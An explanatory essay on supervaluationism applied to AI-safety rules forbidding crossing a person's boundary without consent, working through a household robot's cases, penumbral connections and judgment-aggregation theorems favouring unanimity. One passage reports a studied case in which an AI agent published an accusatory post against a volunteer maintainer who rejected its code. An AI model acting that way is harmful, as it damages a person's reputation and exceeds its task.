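# Supervaluationist tests of whether crossing an agent's boundary is permitted

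## Vague boundaries and the idea of making them precise

Supervaluationism is a philosophical theory of vague words, such as "bald", "heap" and "child", whose correct use leaves some cases open. On this theory, a sentence containing a vague word is true if it is true on every way of making the word precise, and false if it is false on every way. The same idea yields a test for rules that contain vague words. One such rule, found in proposals for safe artificial intelligence, is that a system must not cross the boundary of a person or any other agent without that agent's consent. An agent's boundary separates its inside (for a person, the body, home, accounts and private information) from the rest of the world. A burglar who climbs in through a window clearly crosses a boundary and a passer-by who glances at the house clearly does not, but many actions fall in between, and a machine that must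 obey the rule needs a way to deal with them.

### The proposal to respect boundaries

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Andrew Critch (2022) presented boundaries as something missing from utility theory, the mathematical theory of preference and choice. He uses "boundary" to mean an approximate causal separation between regions of physical space or of an abstract space such as cyberspace. His examples, collected in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local network and the border of a state.

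Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, defends the same view against readers who think boundaries are preferences under another name. On this view, one can respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane intact, without having to find out what it wants. Critch also speculates that different agents can more easily agree to respect boundaries than to respect one another's idiosyncratic wishes, because causation and information mean much the same to everyone.

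It is hard to explain why a virus violates a cell's boundary and nutrients do not without mentioning what is good for the cell, as a reader noted in a comment on another of Lakin's posts, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. Viruses generally do not break through the membrane; the cell lets them in, as it does nutrients. So boundaries probably cannot replace preferences altogether, though a skin or a firewall is still much easier to locate than a preference.

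In the formal version, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch divides the state of the world at each moment into the inside of a living system, its boundary and its environment. He splits the boundary into a passive part, through which the environment acts on the system (roughly, perception), and an active part, through which the system acts on the environment. If the boundary is perfect, someone who knows the present state of the inside and the boundary cannot predict the system's next move any better by also learning the state of the environment. Statisticians call variables that separate others in this way a Markov blanket.

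Real boundaries leak. Critch calls the inward leak "infiltration" and measures it as the information the environment adds to a prediction of the system's next state, beyond what the inside and the boundary already provide. The outward leak, "exfiltration", matters for privacy.

The measure is exact, but it does not remove the vagueness. Infiltration is a matter of degree, and Critch requires only that an intact boundary not have too much of it. He also leaves open whether to average it over time or take its maximum. One deafening noise in an otherwise quiet year could produce a negligible average but an enormous maximum.

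Consent matters because not every boundary crossing is wrong. Critch imagines two paramecia, single-celled organisms, that both open up to exchange DNA. Each crosses the other's boundary without violating it. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* gives the human example of a surgeon who cuts out a tumour. Without an exception for consent, an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation.

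That example comes from David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and who in 2024 had about £50 million from the British government for an AI safety plan. Under the plan, humans keep a very capable system in a box and take from it only plans of action that verifiably meet certain safety criteria, including respect for the natural boundaries of humans. A check of that kind has to return an answer for every plan, including those that are hard to judge.

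In Davidad's account, a boundary divides up a causal model, not a region of space. A causal model is a simplified description of which things in the world affect which. In the part that describes a person, the world affects the person through the senses, and the person affects the world by acting. An action crosses, or "pierces", the boundary if it makes this model predict worse than the best rival model that has the same parts but lets influence cross the boundary in any way. Ordinary speech does not pierce the boundary, because the model already includes hearing as a channel. A sound that damages the listener does, because it changes the listener in a way that cannot be represented in the model as a change of mind.

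### Borderline cases

Davidad gave this account in reply to a reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* who had listed some hard cases, and his verdicts ranged from "definitely not" to "probably". In one case, somebody encloses a house in concrete while the owner is inside. Davidad thought that this probably pierces the owner's boundary, because the ordinary model of a person includes the ability to walk out to the nearby streets. Someone who places the boundary at the skin would say that it doesn't, because nothing touches the owner's body.

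Davidad found advertising harder to classify. An advertisement breaches the boundary if it works through some unprecedented stimulus, but not if it affects decisions as ordinary human dealings do, because the model already contains that channel. He called this a weak point of the concept and added that familiar advertising is already bad enough. Even a complete record of one campaign, including every image, every viewer's brain activity and every purchase, would show how strong the influence was but not settle whether influence of that strength still counts as ordinary persuasion.

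The same problem arises with quantities. A comment under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* raises the question of how much of a toxin one may feed another person before it becomes a boundary violation. The carbon dioxide in one's breath seems harmless, but what about a little ethanol, or a lot? A chemist can measure the dose to the milligram and a doctor can describe its effects, but neither can identify the milligram at which the violation begins, just as nobody can find the point at which sand becomes a heap by counting grains.

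Philosophers call a case borderline when an expression neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the facts. An expression is vague if it can have borderline cases, and *Vague So Untrue* defines vagueness in much this way.

Vagueness is different from ignorance. The entry *Vagueness* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a boy whom nobody can classify as obese or not just by looking at him. His mother may be able to settle the question by weighing and measuring him. He is a borderline case in the strict sense only if no possible inquiry would settle it. Many of the mistakes that AI agents now make about boundaries are closer to ignorance. In the tests of *BARC-Bench* (2026), where a harmless-looking request can have harmful consequences, agents often missed an unstated boundary even though they had already found everything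 they needed to infer it. Those cases had an answer, so better inference would help with them, but it would not help with a borderline case like the ethanol one.

Vagueness also differs from ambiguity, in which a word has two or more separate meanings. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, recall a nineteenth-century court case in New York over whether whale oil was fish oil. The answer depended on whether "fish" covered all sea creatures, as in common speech, or left out mammals, as in zoology. A speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning he had in mind, but he cannot settle a borderline case of a vague word this way, because the word has no second, sharper meaning for him to pick.

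"Boundary" is ambiguous as well as vague. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 261 of 695 cases of failure between users and AI agents as boundary violations, using "boundary" to mean the limit of what the user understood the task to include. In one of these cases, an agent published a post accusing a volunteer maintainer of discrimination after he rejected its code. The agent had plainly gone beyond its task. Whether it also crossed the maintainer's boundary, in the sense of what separates his inside from the world, depends on whether his reputation lies inside that boundary. This is still vague, even though the sense of "boundary" is now fixed.

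*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975) makes the contrast precise with an invented word. Suppose that a whole number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and that these are the only rules for using the word. Then 13, 14 and 15 are borderline. The word has only one meaning, but that meaning is incomplete, so no arithmetic can show whether 14 is nice. For Fine, vagueness is a deficiency of this kind, and deciding how to extend the meaning can remedy it.

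### Sharpenings and truth on all of them

Supervaluationists start from the many ways people could make a vague word precise. In Fine's example, Yul Brynner is bald, Mick Jagger is not, and a man called Herbert is a borderline case. If we pretend that only the number of hairs matters, and Herbert has 25,000, then drawing the line at 30,000 makes him bald and drawing it at 20,000 does not. A sharpening, or "precisification", is a complete way of making the word precise, so that in every case it either applies or does not. A sharpening counts only if it respects what the word already settles, so any acceptable line must count Brynner as bald and Jagger as not bald.

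Supervaluationists call "Brynner is bald" true because it is true on every sharpening that counts, and "Jagger is bald" false because it is false on every one. They call "Herbert is bald" neither, because it is true on some and false on others. Varzi (2007) explains in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* that the lack of precision does not matter if a statement gets the same value on every sharpening.

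In "Herbert is bald or he is not bald", the first half is true if we draw the line for baldness at 30,000 hairs, and the second half is true if we draw it at 20,000. One half or the other is true wherever we draw the line, provided that "bald" has the same line in both halves. The whole sentence is therefore true, although neither half is true by itself. One of the theory's main attractions is that it keeps the theorems of ordinary logic even where vague words leave gaps between truth and falsehood.

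Supervaluationists must also accept the sentence "there is a number of hairs at which a man is bald, while a man with one more hair is not", because every sharpening draws a line somewhere and so makes the sentence true. Yet they say they do not believe in any such line, and some critics doubt that they can honestly do both. The objection matters less for a test of actions, which only has to classify particular actions and can do so without locating the line.

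Bas van Fraassen introduced supervaluations in 1966 to deal with names that refer to nothing. "Pegasus likes liquorice" seems neither true nor false, yet "Pegasus likes liquorice or does not" seems true. Fine applied the method to vagueness in 1975, and Rosanna Keefe defended the resulting theory in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000). *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) cites Fine's work as an early, thorough exposition and Keefe's as a defence. Fine has since proposed another approach, in which vagueness concerns a whole range of cases and not only single ones, but List and colleagues still rank supervaluationism among the best-known accounts of vagueness.

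Supervaluationism is one of several theories of vagueness. According to the epistemic theory, "bald" already has an exact cut-off, and vagueness is ignorance of where it lies. According to degree theories, "Herbert is bald" is true to some degree between 0 (fully false) and 1 (fully true).

### The test for actions

Supervaluationism gives a test for actions if we replace "bald" with "crosses this agent's boundary". The test considers every admissible sharpening, meaning every way of making the boundary fully precise that respects what the idea of a boundary already settles. As far as the boundary is concerned, an action is permitted only if it is permitted under every sharpening, and forbidden only if it is forbidden under every sharpening. Otherwise its status is indeterminate.

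A stranger who cuts open a sleeping man crosses the man's boundary on every reasonable sharpening, meaning every reasonable way of making the boundary precise. Someone who breathes out in the same room does not cross it on any of them. A host who puts a spoonful of brandy in a guest's dessert without mentioning it presumably crosses the guest's boundary on some sharpenings but not others.

These verdicts depend on which sharpenings count. If the list includes one on which exhaled carbon dioxide crosses a boundary, breathing near other people is no longer permitted. If it leaves out every sharpening on which the brandy crosses one, the dessert is permitted. This raises the question of who decides the list, since the designers of an AI system, its users and the people on whom it might intrude have different reasons for wanting the line in one place or another. An agent that does only what every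 sharpening permits can lose options when a sharpening is added but never gain any, so a long enough list might leave it with nothing useful to do.

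## Permitted, forbidden or indeterminate: the three verdicts defined

Once somebody has settled which sharpenings count, the rest of the test is mechanical. Take a household robot that must not cross anyone's boundary without that person's consent. A sharpening draws everybody's boundary completely, so for each action open to the robot it fixes whether the action crosses a boundary, and whose. An action is forbidden on a sharpening if, with the lines drawn that way, it crosses the boundary of someone who has not consented. Otherwise it is permitted on that sharpening. If S is the set of all admissible sharpenings, then an action is

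- super-permitted if it is permitted on every sharpening in S;
- super-forbidden if it is forbidden on every sharpening in S;
- indeterminate if it is permitted on some sharpenings in S and forbidden on others.

Every action receives exactly one of these verdicts, because each sharpening either permits an action or forbids it. This requires S to contain at least one sharpening. If S were empty, every action would count as both super-permitted and super-forbidden, since no sharpening would forbid it and none would permit it. If S contains exactly one sharpening, no action is indeterminate and the test becomes an ordinary rule with a sharp line.

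The definitions follow Varzi's for statements, which he calls super-true or super-false when all the admissible sharpenings agree on them. He also notes that one can sharpen a whole language or only the words in the statement at hand. The robot's designers can do the second, which is easier. They have to make "boundary" precise, and "consent" if it is in doubt, but not unrelated words such as "bald". The verdict concerns only the boundary, so an action such as vacuuming at three in the morning may cross nobody's boundary and still be a bad idea.

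In *A decision theory for imprecise probabilities*, Rinard (2015) applied the same scheme to rational choice by people whose beliefs are too rough for a single probability. Some philosophers represent such a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, each of which gives every event an exact probability. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain anywhere from 30 to 60 per cent and can pay £4 for a bet that returns £10 if it rains. At 30 per cent the bet is worth £3, so she should refuse it, but at 60 per cent it is worth £6, so she should accept.

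Adam Elga and others had argued that no plausible theory of decision fits beliefs of this kind. Rinard responded by treating each probability function as a sharpening. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible according to every function in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is impermissible according to every one. If it is permissible according to some functions but not others, as with the bet, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible. She thought the problem had seemed insoluble because both sides assumed that a decision theory must classify every action as permissible or impermissible. The three verdicts leave open what a person should choose when permissibility is indeterminate. The boundary test uses the same verdicts but replaces the probability functions with ways of drawing the boundary.

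### The robot in Ana's house

Suppose the robot works in a house that Ana shares with other people, and she has not consented to any of the actions below. Her boundary has three admissible sharpenings, all of which include her body. The access sharpening also includes whatever she has locked or restricted, the ownership sharpening includes whatever she owns, and the information sharpening includes any unpublished information about her.

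| Action | Access | Ownership | Information | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming the shared hall | permitted | permitted | permitted | super-permitted |
| Reading an unlocked note about Ana's health that someone else left in a shared folder | permitted | permitted | forbidden | indeterminate |
| Moving Ana's unlocked bicycle | permitted | forbidden | permitted | indeterminate |
| Opening Ana's locked diary | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | super-forbidden |

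The note does not belong to Ana and she has not restricted access to the folder, so reading it is forbidden only if her boundary includes information about her. She left the bicycle unlocked and it reveals nothing about her, so using it is forbidden only if her boundary includes what she owns. Each action is permitted on two of the three sharpenings, but both verdicts are indeterminate because the test permits an action only if it is permitted on all three.

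Every sharpening forbids opening the diary, whether because it is locked, because it belongs to Ana, or because it contains things she has told nobody. Only the verdicts have to match, so people who would never settle on a single account of what a boundary protects can still agree that opening the diary is forbidden.

Three sharpenings are a simplification. "Owns" is itself vague, for example if Ana and her brother each paid part of the bicycle's price and never discussed whose it was. A complete sharpening has to settle such cases too, so a realistic S would contain many variants of each of the three.

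Supervaluationists often add the word "definitely" to the language, so that "definitely P" is true if P is true on every admissible sharpening. Moving the bicycle is then neither definitely permitted nor definitely forbidden. So "the robot is not definitely permitted to move the bicycle" is true, but "the robot is definitely not permitted to move the bicycle" is false. A designer confuses these two claims by programming the robot to treat everything that fails the test for permission as a proven violation.

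### A tree that belongs to one neighbour or the other

The robot sometimes needs to look at more than Ana's boundary to work out a verdict, although her boundary was enough in the cases so far. Suppose the deeds to Ana's garden and her neighbour Carl's put the border "along the hedge". The hedge is a metre thick, with a small tree growing in the middle, and neither the deeds nor local custom settles which side of the hedge counts. Suppose also, unlike in the table, that every admissible sharpening puts a person's garden inside that person's boundary. Each sharpening then puts the tree in exactly one garden, Ana's on some and Carl's on the rest, because Ana's garden ends where Carl's begins.

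Fine calls a logical link of this kind between borderline cases a penumbral connection. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two words makes both apply to the same thing. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite, because nothing prevents it from being both.

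If the robot fells the tree without asking anyone, it crosses Ana's boundary on some sharpenings and Carl's on all the others. Felling the tree is therefore super-forbidden, even though it is indeterminate whose boundary the robot crosses. If only Ana agrees, felling the tree is permitted on the sharpenings where the tree is hers but forbidden on those where it is Carl's, so the verdict is indeterminate. If both agree, it is super-permitted, and the robot can proceed without anyone having to decide where the border runs.

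Strong Kleene Logic, a well-known system described by List and colleagues, labels each basic statement true, false or indeterminate and combines the labels using a table. Its basic statements get the same labels as in supervaluationism. A statement with "or" is true if at least one part is true, false if both parts are false, and indeterminate in all other cases. Both parts of "The felling crosses Ana's boundary or Carl's" are indeterminate, so the whole statement is indeterminate too, and the robot does not get the clear prohibition that supervaluationism would give.

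A more complex table would not help. "The felling crosses Ana's boundary or it crosses Ana's boundary" just means that it crosses Ana's boundary, so that statement must be indeterminate. "The felling crosses Ana's boundary or it crosses Carl's" must be true. Both statements join two indeterminate parts by "or", so a table based only on the labels of the parts must give them the same verdict. Fine makes this argument about the pink and red blob and extends it to systems with more than three values, including those based on degrees of truth. The usual rule for degrees gives an "or" statement the value of its higher part. If the tree is Ana's to degree 0.5 and Carl's to degree 0.5, the statement that it belongs to one of them is also true only to degree 0.5.

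The remedy is to evaluate the whole statement on each sharpening and then compare the results. A robot that stored only "indeterminate" beside Ana's name and beside Carl's would lose the information it needed to leave the tree alone.

Other penumbral connections order borderline cases. Nobody can say exactly how much brandy a host may put in a guest's dessert without mentioning it, but on any sharpening where one spoonful crosses the guest's boundary, two spoonfuls must cross it too. Fine compares a vague expression to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it. Penumbral connections are among those notes. They allow many completions but rule out any whose parts do not fit together.

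### A wrong without a definite victim

The verdict on the tree oddly implies that it is true that the robot has wronged Ana or Carl, but not true that it has wronged Ana, and not true that it has wronged Carl. We normally expect a wrong to have a particular victim, who can complain about it or forgive it, but here there is no particular person of whom it is true that they have a claim. Critics of supervaluationism object to any "or" statement that is true without a true part, just as they object to the statement that some exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest.

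The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Tye's version of the objection. If a sentence would come out true however we made it precise, that does not show it is true now, but at best that it would have been true if we had made it precise. On this view, felling the tree would have wronged Ana if the border had been drawn on Carl's side of the hedge, and would have wronged Carl if it had been drawn on hers, but nobody has drawn it.

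Fine replies that the objection equivocates on "true". On any one sharpening, a true "or" statement has a true part, and the felling has a definite victim. But if "true" means true on all sharpenings, the part that makes the statement true can change from one sharpening to the next, as in "Herbert is bald or he is not bald". Fine finds the same pattern in ambiguous sentences. If John has gone to the river bank to fish, then "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both meanings of "bank", but neither half is true on both.

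Insisting that a true "or" statement must have a true part also has awkward consequences. Dorr (2005), in *Supervaluationism*, derives such statements from ones that sound harmless. In the case of the tree, the argument starts from "the felling leaves Ana's boundary intact and leaves Carl's boundary intact". Each half of this statement is indeterminate, but the whole is plainly false because the tree does not stand on no man's land. The statement's denial is therefore true. By one of De Morgan's laws, to deny "P and Q" is to assert "not P or not Q", so it is true that the felling fails to leave Ana's boundary intact or fails to leave Carl's intact. Cancelling the double negatives gives "it crosses Ana's boundary or it crosses Carl's". A critic has to reject one of these laws or hold that it is not quite false that the tree stands on no man's land. The point is still debated, and Donnelly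 (2025), in *Vagueness without truth functionality?*, sides with the supervaluationists.

Fine's reply seems enough for a robot that has to decide whether to fell the tree. Even someone who accepts Tye's objection agrees that felling it would be a wrong wherever one drew the border, and this is reason enough not to do it. The difficulty is more serious if the robot fells the tree anyway. It then owes somebody a new one, but the test does not determine whether that is Ana or Carl. The neighbours or a court would have to draw the border or divide the compensation.

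### Ignorance, gaps in the rule and dilemmas

An indeterminate verdict is easy to confuse with other situations in which an agent does not know what to do, most commonly ignorance. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, compares two versions of a story about a promise. In one, you may have promised at a party to vote for Mary, but you cannot remember. In the other, you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous and you were neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. You could ask other guests about the first case, but there is nothing left to find out in the second. Williams notes that it then seems out of place even to wonder whether you promised or to hope that you did not.

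The robot may also be unsure whether a drawer is locked, but it can check by trying the handle, and it has no comparable test for the bicycle.

Those who hold the epistemic theory of vagueness deny a difference in kind because they think exactly one sharpening is correct. They say the same about moral words. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) gives the example of someone who can save either a friend or a group of strangers. It is permissible to save the friend rather than a few strangers, but not rather than very many, and thirteen may be a borderline number. On the epistemic theory, choosing the friend becomes wrong at an exact number of strangers, though perhaps nobody could ever discover it.

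The disagreement affects how a robot should reason. If one sharpening is correct but the robot doesn't know which, and it has no reason to favour any of the three in the table, it can give each a probability of one third. Moving the bicycle then has a one-in-three chance of crossing Ana's boundary, and the robot can weigh this risk like any other. Someone who believes in gaps between truth and falsehood cannot assign that one-third probability. According to Williams, such a person should have no confidence in an indeterminate statement or in its denial, since he knows that neither is true.

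A case that a rule does not cover is different again. The boundary rule does not determine whether the robot should start with the hall or the kitchen. Both are super-permitted, so the robot may start with either. Some duties leave a choice open in another way. Dougherty mentions the duty of beneficence, which requires us to do something to help others but does not determine what. Choosing between two charities is not a borderline case of "help", and making the word more precise would not determine which charity to choose.

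If Ana has no bicycle, "Ana's bicycle is locked" arguably lacks a truth value because, as in the sentence about Pegasus, the subject refers to nothing. Fine notes that a decision about meaning can close only the truth-value gaps that come from vagueness, so making "locked" more precise would not close this one.

In a moral dilemma, by contrast, the rule may be clear. Suppose the robot's brakes fail on a ramp and it can steer only into Ana or Carl. Both actions cross the boundary of a person's body on every sharpening, so both are super-forbidden and the robot has no permissible option. Moving the bicycle is instead indeterminate, because neither "permitted" nor "forbidden" is true of it.

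Subvaluationists, who call a statement true if it is true on at least one sharpening, come closer to treating indeterminate cases and moral dilemmas alike. On their theory, the robot is both permitted and forbidden to move the bicycle. List and colleagues note that the theory can also describe a moral dilemma as an action that is both right and wrong. Fine suspects that the dispute between "neither" and "both" is merely verbal, because each can be translated into the other. But the difference affects what the robot may do when a rule contains the word "true".

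### Three wordings of the same rule

Williams uses the bower bird, which loves blue things, to show how the wording of a rule can matter. He supposes that the value of an outcome for the bird equals the number of blue objects in it. The bird can peck right, which produces one clearly blue object, or peck left, which produces two borderline blue objects. It can also do nothing.

Which way the bird should peck can depend on whether we count the things that are blue or the things of which it is true that they are blue, though the two wordings seem equivalent. If we count the blue things, it is indeterminate whether pecking left adds two or nothing, so it is indeterminate which way the bird should peck. If we count the things of which it is true that they are blue, and borderline cases are neither true nor false, then pecking left adds nothing, so the bird should peck right.

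In classical logic the wordings are equivalent, because "it is true that P" holds exactly when P does. Anyone who accepts truth-value gaps has to give up this principle. Let P be "moving the bicycle crosses Ana's boundary", and suppose that P is neither true nor false. Since P is not true, the principle gives us not-P. But not-P is not true either, so we also get not-not-P, which contradicts not-P. The principle fails because P can hold on one sharpening, such as the ownership sharpening, while "it is true that P" fails even there, since truth requires all the sharpenings to agree.

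Williams finds the same split in moral prohibitions. A rule against breaking promises can become a rule that it must never be true that one breaks a promise, or a rule that one must make what one promised true. The boundary rule splits in the same way:

| Wording | Vacuum the hall | Move the bicycle | Open the diary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not cross | complies | indeterminate | violates |
| Do not make it true that you cross | complies | complies | violates |
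| Make it true that you do not cross | complies | violates | violates |

The rule "Do not cross" is vague because "boundary" is vague. It is indeterminate whether the robot obeys the rule when it moves the bicycle, so the robot needs further instruction before it can act.

"Do not make it true that you cross" excludes an action only if it crosses a boundary without consent on every sharpening. This gives the lenient rule, which permits any action that is not super-forbidden. Under this rule, the robot may move the bicycle and read the note, but it may not open the diary or cut down the tree.

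The instruction "Make it true that you do not cross" requires an action that, on every sharpening, crosses no boundary without consent. The strict rule is therefore to do only what is super-permitted. Of the actions considered so far, the robot may vacuum the hall, and it may fell the tree if both neighbours have agreed.

Both derivations take "true" to mean true on every sharpening, but for a subvaluationist, one sharpening is enough. Moving the bicycle then makes it true that the robot crosses and also true that it does not, so the wording that gave the lenient rule now excludes the action, and the wording that gave the strict rule allows it. Designers who want one of these rules would do better to define it with "every sharpening" or "some sharpening" and leave out the word "true". Even then, as Williams warns about rules of this sort, borderline cases can return if it is vague which sharpenings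 are admissible.

The lenient rule also gives different results depending on whether the robot applies it to single steps or to whole plans. Suppose Ana has locked the laundry room, which belongs to the landlord and contains nothing of hers and no information about her. Entering it is forbidden only on the access sharpening. If the robot reads the note, moves the bicycle and enters the laundry room, the lenient rule allows each step because each is indeterminate. But reading the note is forbidden on the information sharpening, and moving the bicycle is forbidden on the ownership sharpening. The robot therefore crosses Ana's boundary at some step on every sharpening, so the plan as a whole is super-forbidden.

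Fine mentions a similar pattern in the logic of duty, where two things may each be indifferent although doing both is forbidden. The strict rule avoids this problem if a plan crosses a boundary only when one of its steps does, because a plan whose steps cross no boundary on any sharpening then crosses none itself. A robot that follows the lenient rule must check the whole plan before starting, or keep a record of what it has already done to Ana on each sharpening.

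## Why every sharpening must agree, and not just most

The strict rule permits an action if every sharpening permits it, and the lenient rule permits it if at least one does. A designer could also require a majority of the sharpenings or a fixed quota, such as 80 per cent, or could pick one sharpening and ignore the others. A majority looks like the natural compromise. It would let the robot read the note about Ana's health and move her unlocked bicycle, because two of the three sharpenings permit each action.

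Suppose the robot is considering both reading the note and moving the bicycle, and that a sharpening permits two actions together exactly when it permits each of them. The access sharpening then permits the pair, but the ownership sharpening rules out moving the bicycle and the information sharpening rules out reading the note, so two of the three forbid the pair. A robot that follows the majority may read the note and may move the bicycle but must not do both, and no single way of drawing Ana's boundary gives that combination of verdicts.

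The same thing can happen in court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which a defendant is liable if and only if his contract forbade a certain action and he performed it. One of three judges accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Two judges therefore accept each condition, but two also reject liability. Judgment aggregation, the theory that grew out of such cases, studies how to combine several people's judgments on logically connected questions. List and colleagues apply it to vagueness by replacing the judges with sharpenings.

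### Five conditions that only unanimity meets

List and colleagues start from five conditions on any rule that turns the verdicts of many sharpenings into one overall verdict:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of complete and consistent verdicts that the sharpenings might return.
- Closure: whatever follows logically from true sentences is also true.
- Global unanimity: if the sharpenings agree about everything, the overall verdict is what they agree on.
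- Independence: whether a sentence is true overall depends only on which sharpenings make that sentence true, whatever they imply about other sentences.
- Sensitivity: each sharpening makes a difference to the overall verdict in at least one possible case.

None of these five conditions by itself requires all the sharpenings to agree before a sentence counts as true. But supervaluationism is the only rule that meets all five, provided that the sentences under consideration include the negation of each sentence and the conjunction of any two.

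A set of sharpenings is "winning" if a sentence counts as true whenever it is true on exactly those sharpenings. Because of independence, the winning sets describe the whole rule, and List and colleagues derive from closure that the same sets are winning for every sentence. By global unanimity, the set of all sharpenings is winning and the empty set is not. Adding sharpenings to a winning set leaves it winning, because if P is true overall, then so is "P or Q", which can be true on more sharpenings than P.

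Suppose that two sets of sharpenings win, and that "the robot may read the note" is true on exactly the sharpenings in the first set and "the robot may move the bicycle" on exactly those in the second. Both sentences count as true, so by closure "the robot may do both" also counts as true. But that sentence is true only on the sharpenings that the two sets share, so their overlap must also win. In Ana's house, the access and ownership sharpenings form one majority, and the access and information sharpenings form another. These majorities share only the access sharpening, which is not a majority.

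A quota can also permit each of two actions without permitting both. Suppose there are ten sharpenings and the quota is 80 per cent. If one action is permitted on sharpenings 1 to 8 and another on 3 to 10, each meets the quota, but only six sharpenings permit both. Lowering the quota to six would not help, because combining more sentences can shrink the overlap further. Five sentences could each be false on a different two of the ten sharpenings, so that all five are never true on the same sharpening. Each would meet the quota, so if a conjunction of true sentences must be true, their conjunction would count as true despite being true on no sharpening.

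If there are finitely many sharpenings and the overlap of any two winning sets is also a winning set, then one smallest winning set lies inside all the others. A sentence is then true overall exactly when it is true on every sharpening in that smallest set. Voting theorists call such a rule an oligarchy. Sharpenings outside the set never affect whether a sentence is true overall, so sensitivity requires the set to contain every sharpening, which makes the rule unanimity.

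A real boundary may have infinitely many sharpenings, since a limit on noise could fall at any loudness. The first four conditions then also allow the rule "true on all but finitely many sharpenings". Under that rule, no single sharpening can change a verdict, so the sensitivity condition excludes it and the theorem still holds.

A designer who cares more about permissions than truth can get a similar result from weaker assumptions. Suppose the robot answers yes or no to each action and each pair of actions, judges each question separately, and permits a pair exactly when it permits both actions. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) reports that, under mild constraints, only oligarchies meet these conditions. An oligarchy that includes every sharpening answers yes if all of them do and no otherwise, which is the strict rule.

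Allowing occasional mistakes about pairs does not add many options. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) describes results showing that a rule that comes close to handling "and" correctly must also be close to an oligarchy. But closeness here is measured by how many of the possible combinations of verdicts two rules treat alike. The sharpenings of one boundary presumably agree about most actions, so a high quota might go wrong less often in a real house than in this calculation.

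### One sharpening is enough, or one decides

The lenient rule corresponds to subvaluationism, which counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one sharpening. List and colleagues obtain it by keeping four of the conditions and replacing closure with its mirror image, which they call rejection-closure. Roughly, this condition concerns what follows from rejecting sentences instead of accepting them. For example, if neither P nor Q is true, "P or Q" must not be true either. Critics such as Tye ask for this when they insist that a true "or" statement must have a true part.

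Subvaluationism meets that demand, but it allows two sentences to be true when their conjunction is not. In the example of the tree in the hedge, "the tree is Ana's" and "the tree is Carl's" are both true, but "the tree is Ana's and the tree is Carl's" is not, because it is true on no sharpening. The robot therefore cannot safely combine two sentences that it accepts. For the same reason, the lenient rule can allow every step of a plan that all the sharpenings forbid.

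No rule that meets the other conditions can have both kinds of closure, with every sentence either true or false and none both, because one kind forces supervaluationism and the other forces subvaluationism. If we drop sensitivity, such rules exist, but each is the dictatorship of a single sharpening.

The reason is that, without gaps, either a set of sharpenings or the set of all the others must win. Suppose the smallest winning set had two or more members, and pick one of them. If it wins alone, the set was not the smallest. If all the other sharpenings win together, their overlap with the smallest set is a still smaller winning set. Since both are impossible, the smallest set has exactly one member. (With infinitely many sharpenings there are other such rules, but nobody can write one down explicitly.)

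List and colleagues link this theorem to the epistemic theory of vagueness, because in both a single sharpening determines the verdict but is not identified. The theorem is closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining voters' preferences meets a few modest conditions unless one voter decides everything.

Letting one sharpening decide every case is easy to program, and the robot never faces an indeterminate case. If the access sharpening decides, the robot may read the note, move the bicycle, or do both. But the designer has to justify why Ana's boundary protects what she locks and not what she owns. An epistemic theorist holds that the meaning of "boundary" already settles this, even if nobody can find out how. A designer who picks the access sharpening because locks are easy to detect can't appeal to the word's meaning in this way.

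### How high a consistent quota must be

A quota can fail closure without producing a contradiction. In the example with ten sharpenings, six permit the pair and four forbid it, so the 80 per cent quota gives no verdict, which is awkward but consistent. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives the exact conditions under which a quota avoids contradictions.

The bound depends on k, the number of sentences in the largest set that cannot all be true together but could be if any one were removed. For the note and the bicycle, that set is "the robot may read the note", "the robot may move the bicycle" and "the robot may not do both", so k is 3. A quota above (k-1)/k, which here is two thirds, guarantees consistency. If each of the three sentences were true on more than two thirds of the sharpenings, each would fail on less than a third. The failures together could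 not cover all the sharpenings, so all three sentences would be true on at least one, which is impossible.

The bound is higher for a plan with more steps. If the robot considers four actions and the plan of doing all four, k is 5 and the quota must exceed 80 per cent. Suppose sharpenings 1 and 2 forbid only the first action, 3 and 4 only the second, 5 and 6 only the third, and 7 and 8 only the fourth, while 9 and 10 permit everything. Eight of the ten sharpenings permit any given action, and eight forbid the plan. A quota of exactly 80 per cent therefore permits each of the four actions but forbids doing all of them.

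If we add a fifth action that only sharpenings 9 and 10 forbid, the quota permits every step although all ten sharpenings forbid the whole plan. *Local Supermajorities* (Cariani 2015) uses an example of the same form to show that no fixed quota below 100 per cent is safe for every set of questions. Even a 99 per cent quota fails if there are 100 sharpenings and each forbids a different one of 100 small tasks. With only ten sharpenings, a plan with nine steps raises the bound to 90 per cent, and the only way to exceed that is to require all ten.

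A quota above the bound still lacks closure. Dietrich and List prove that a uniform quota short of unanimity has closure only if k is at most 2, that is, only if no two accepted sentences ever jointly imply a third. A robot with such a quota cannot reason from its own permissions. Even if it knew that it may do each of twenty things, it would have to check more than a million combinations to learn which of them it may do in one day.

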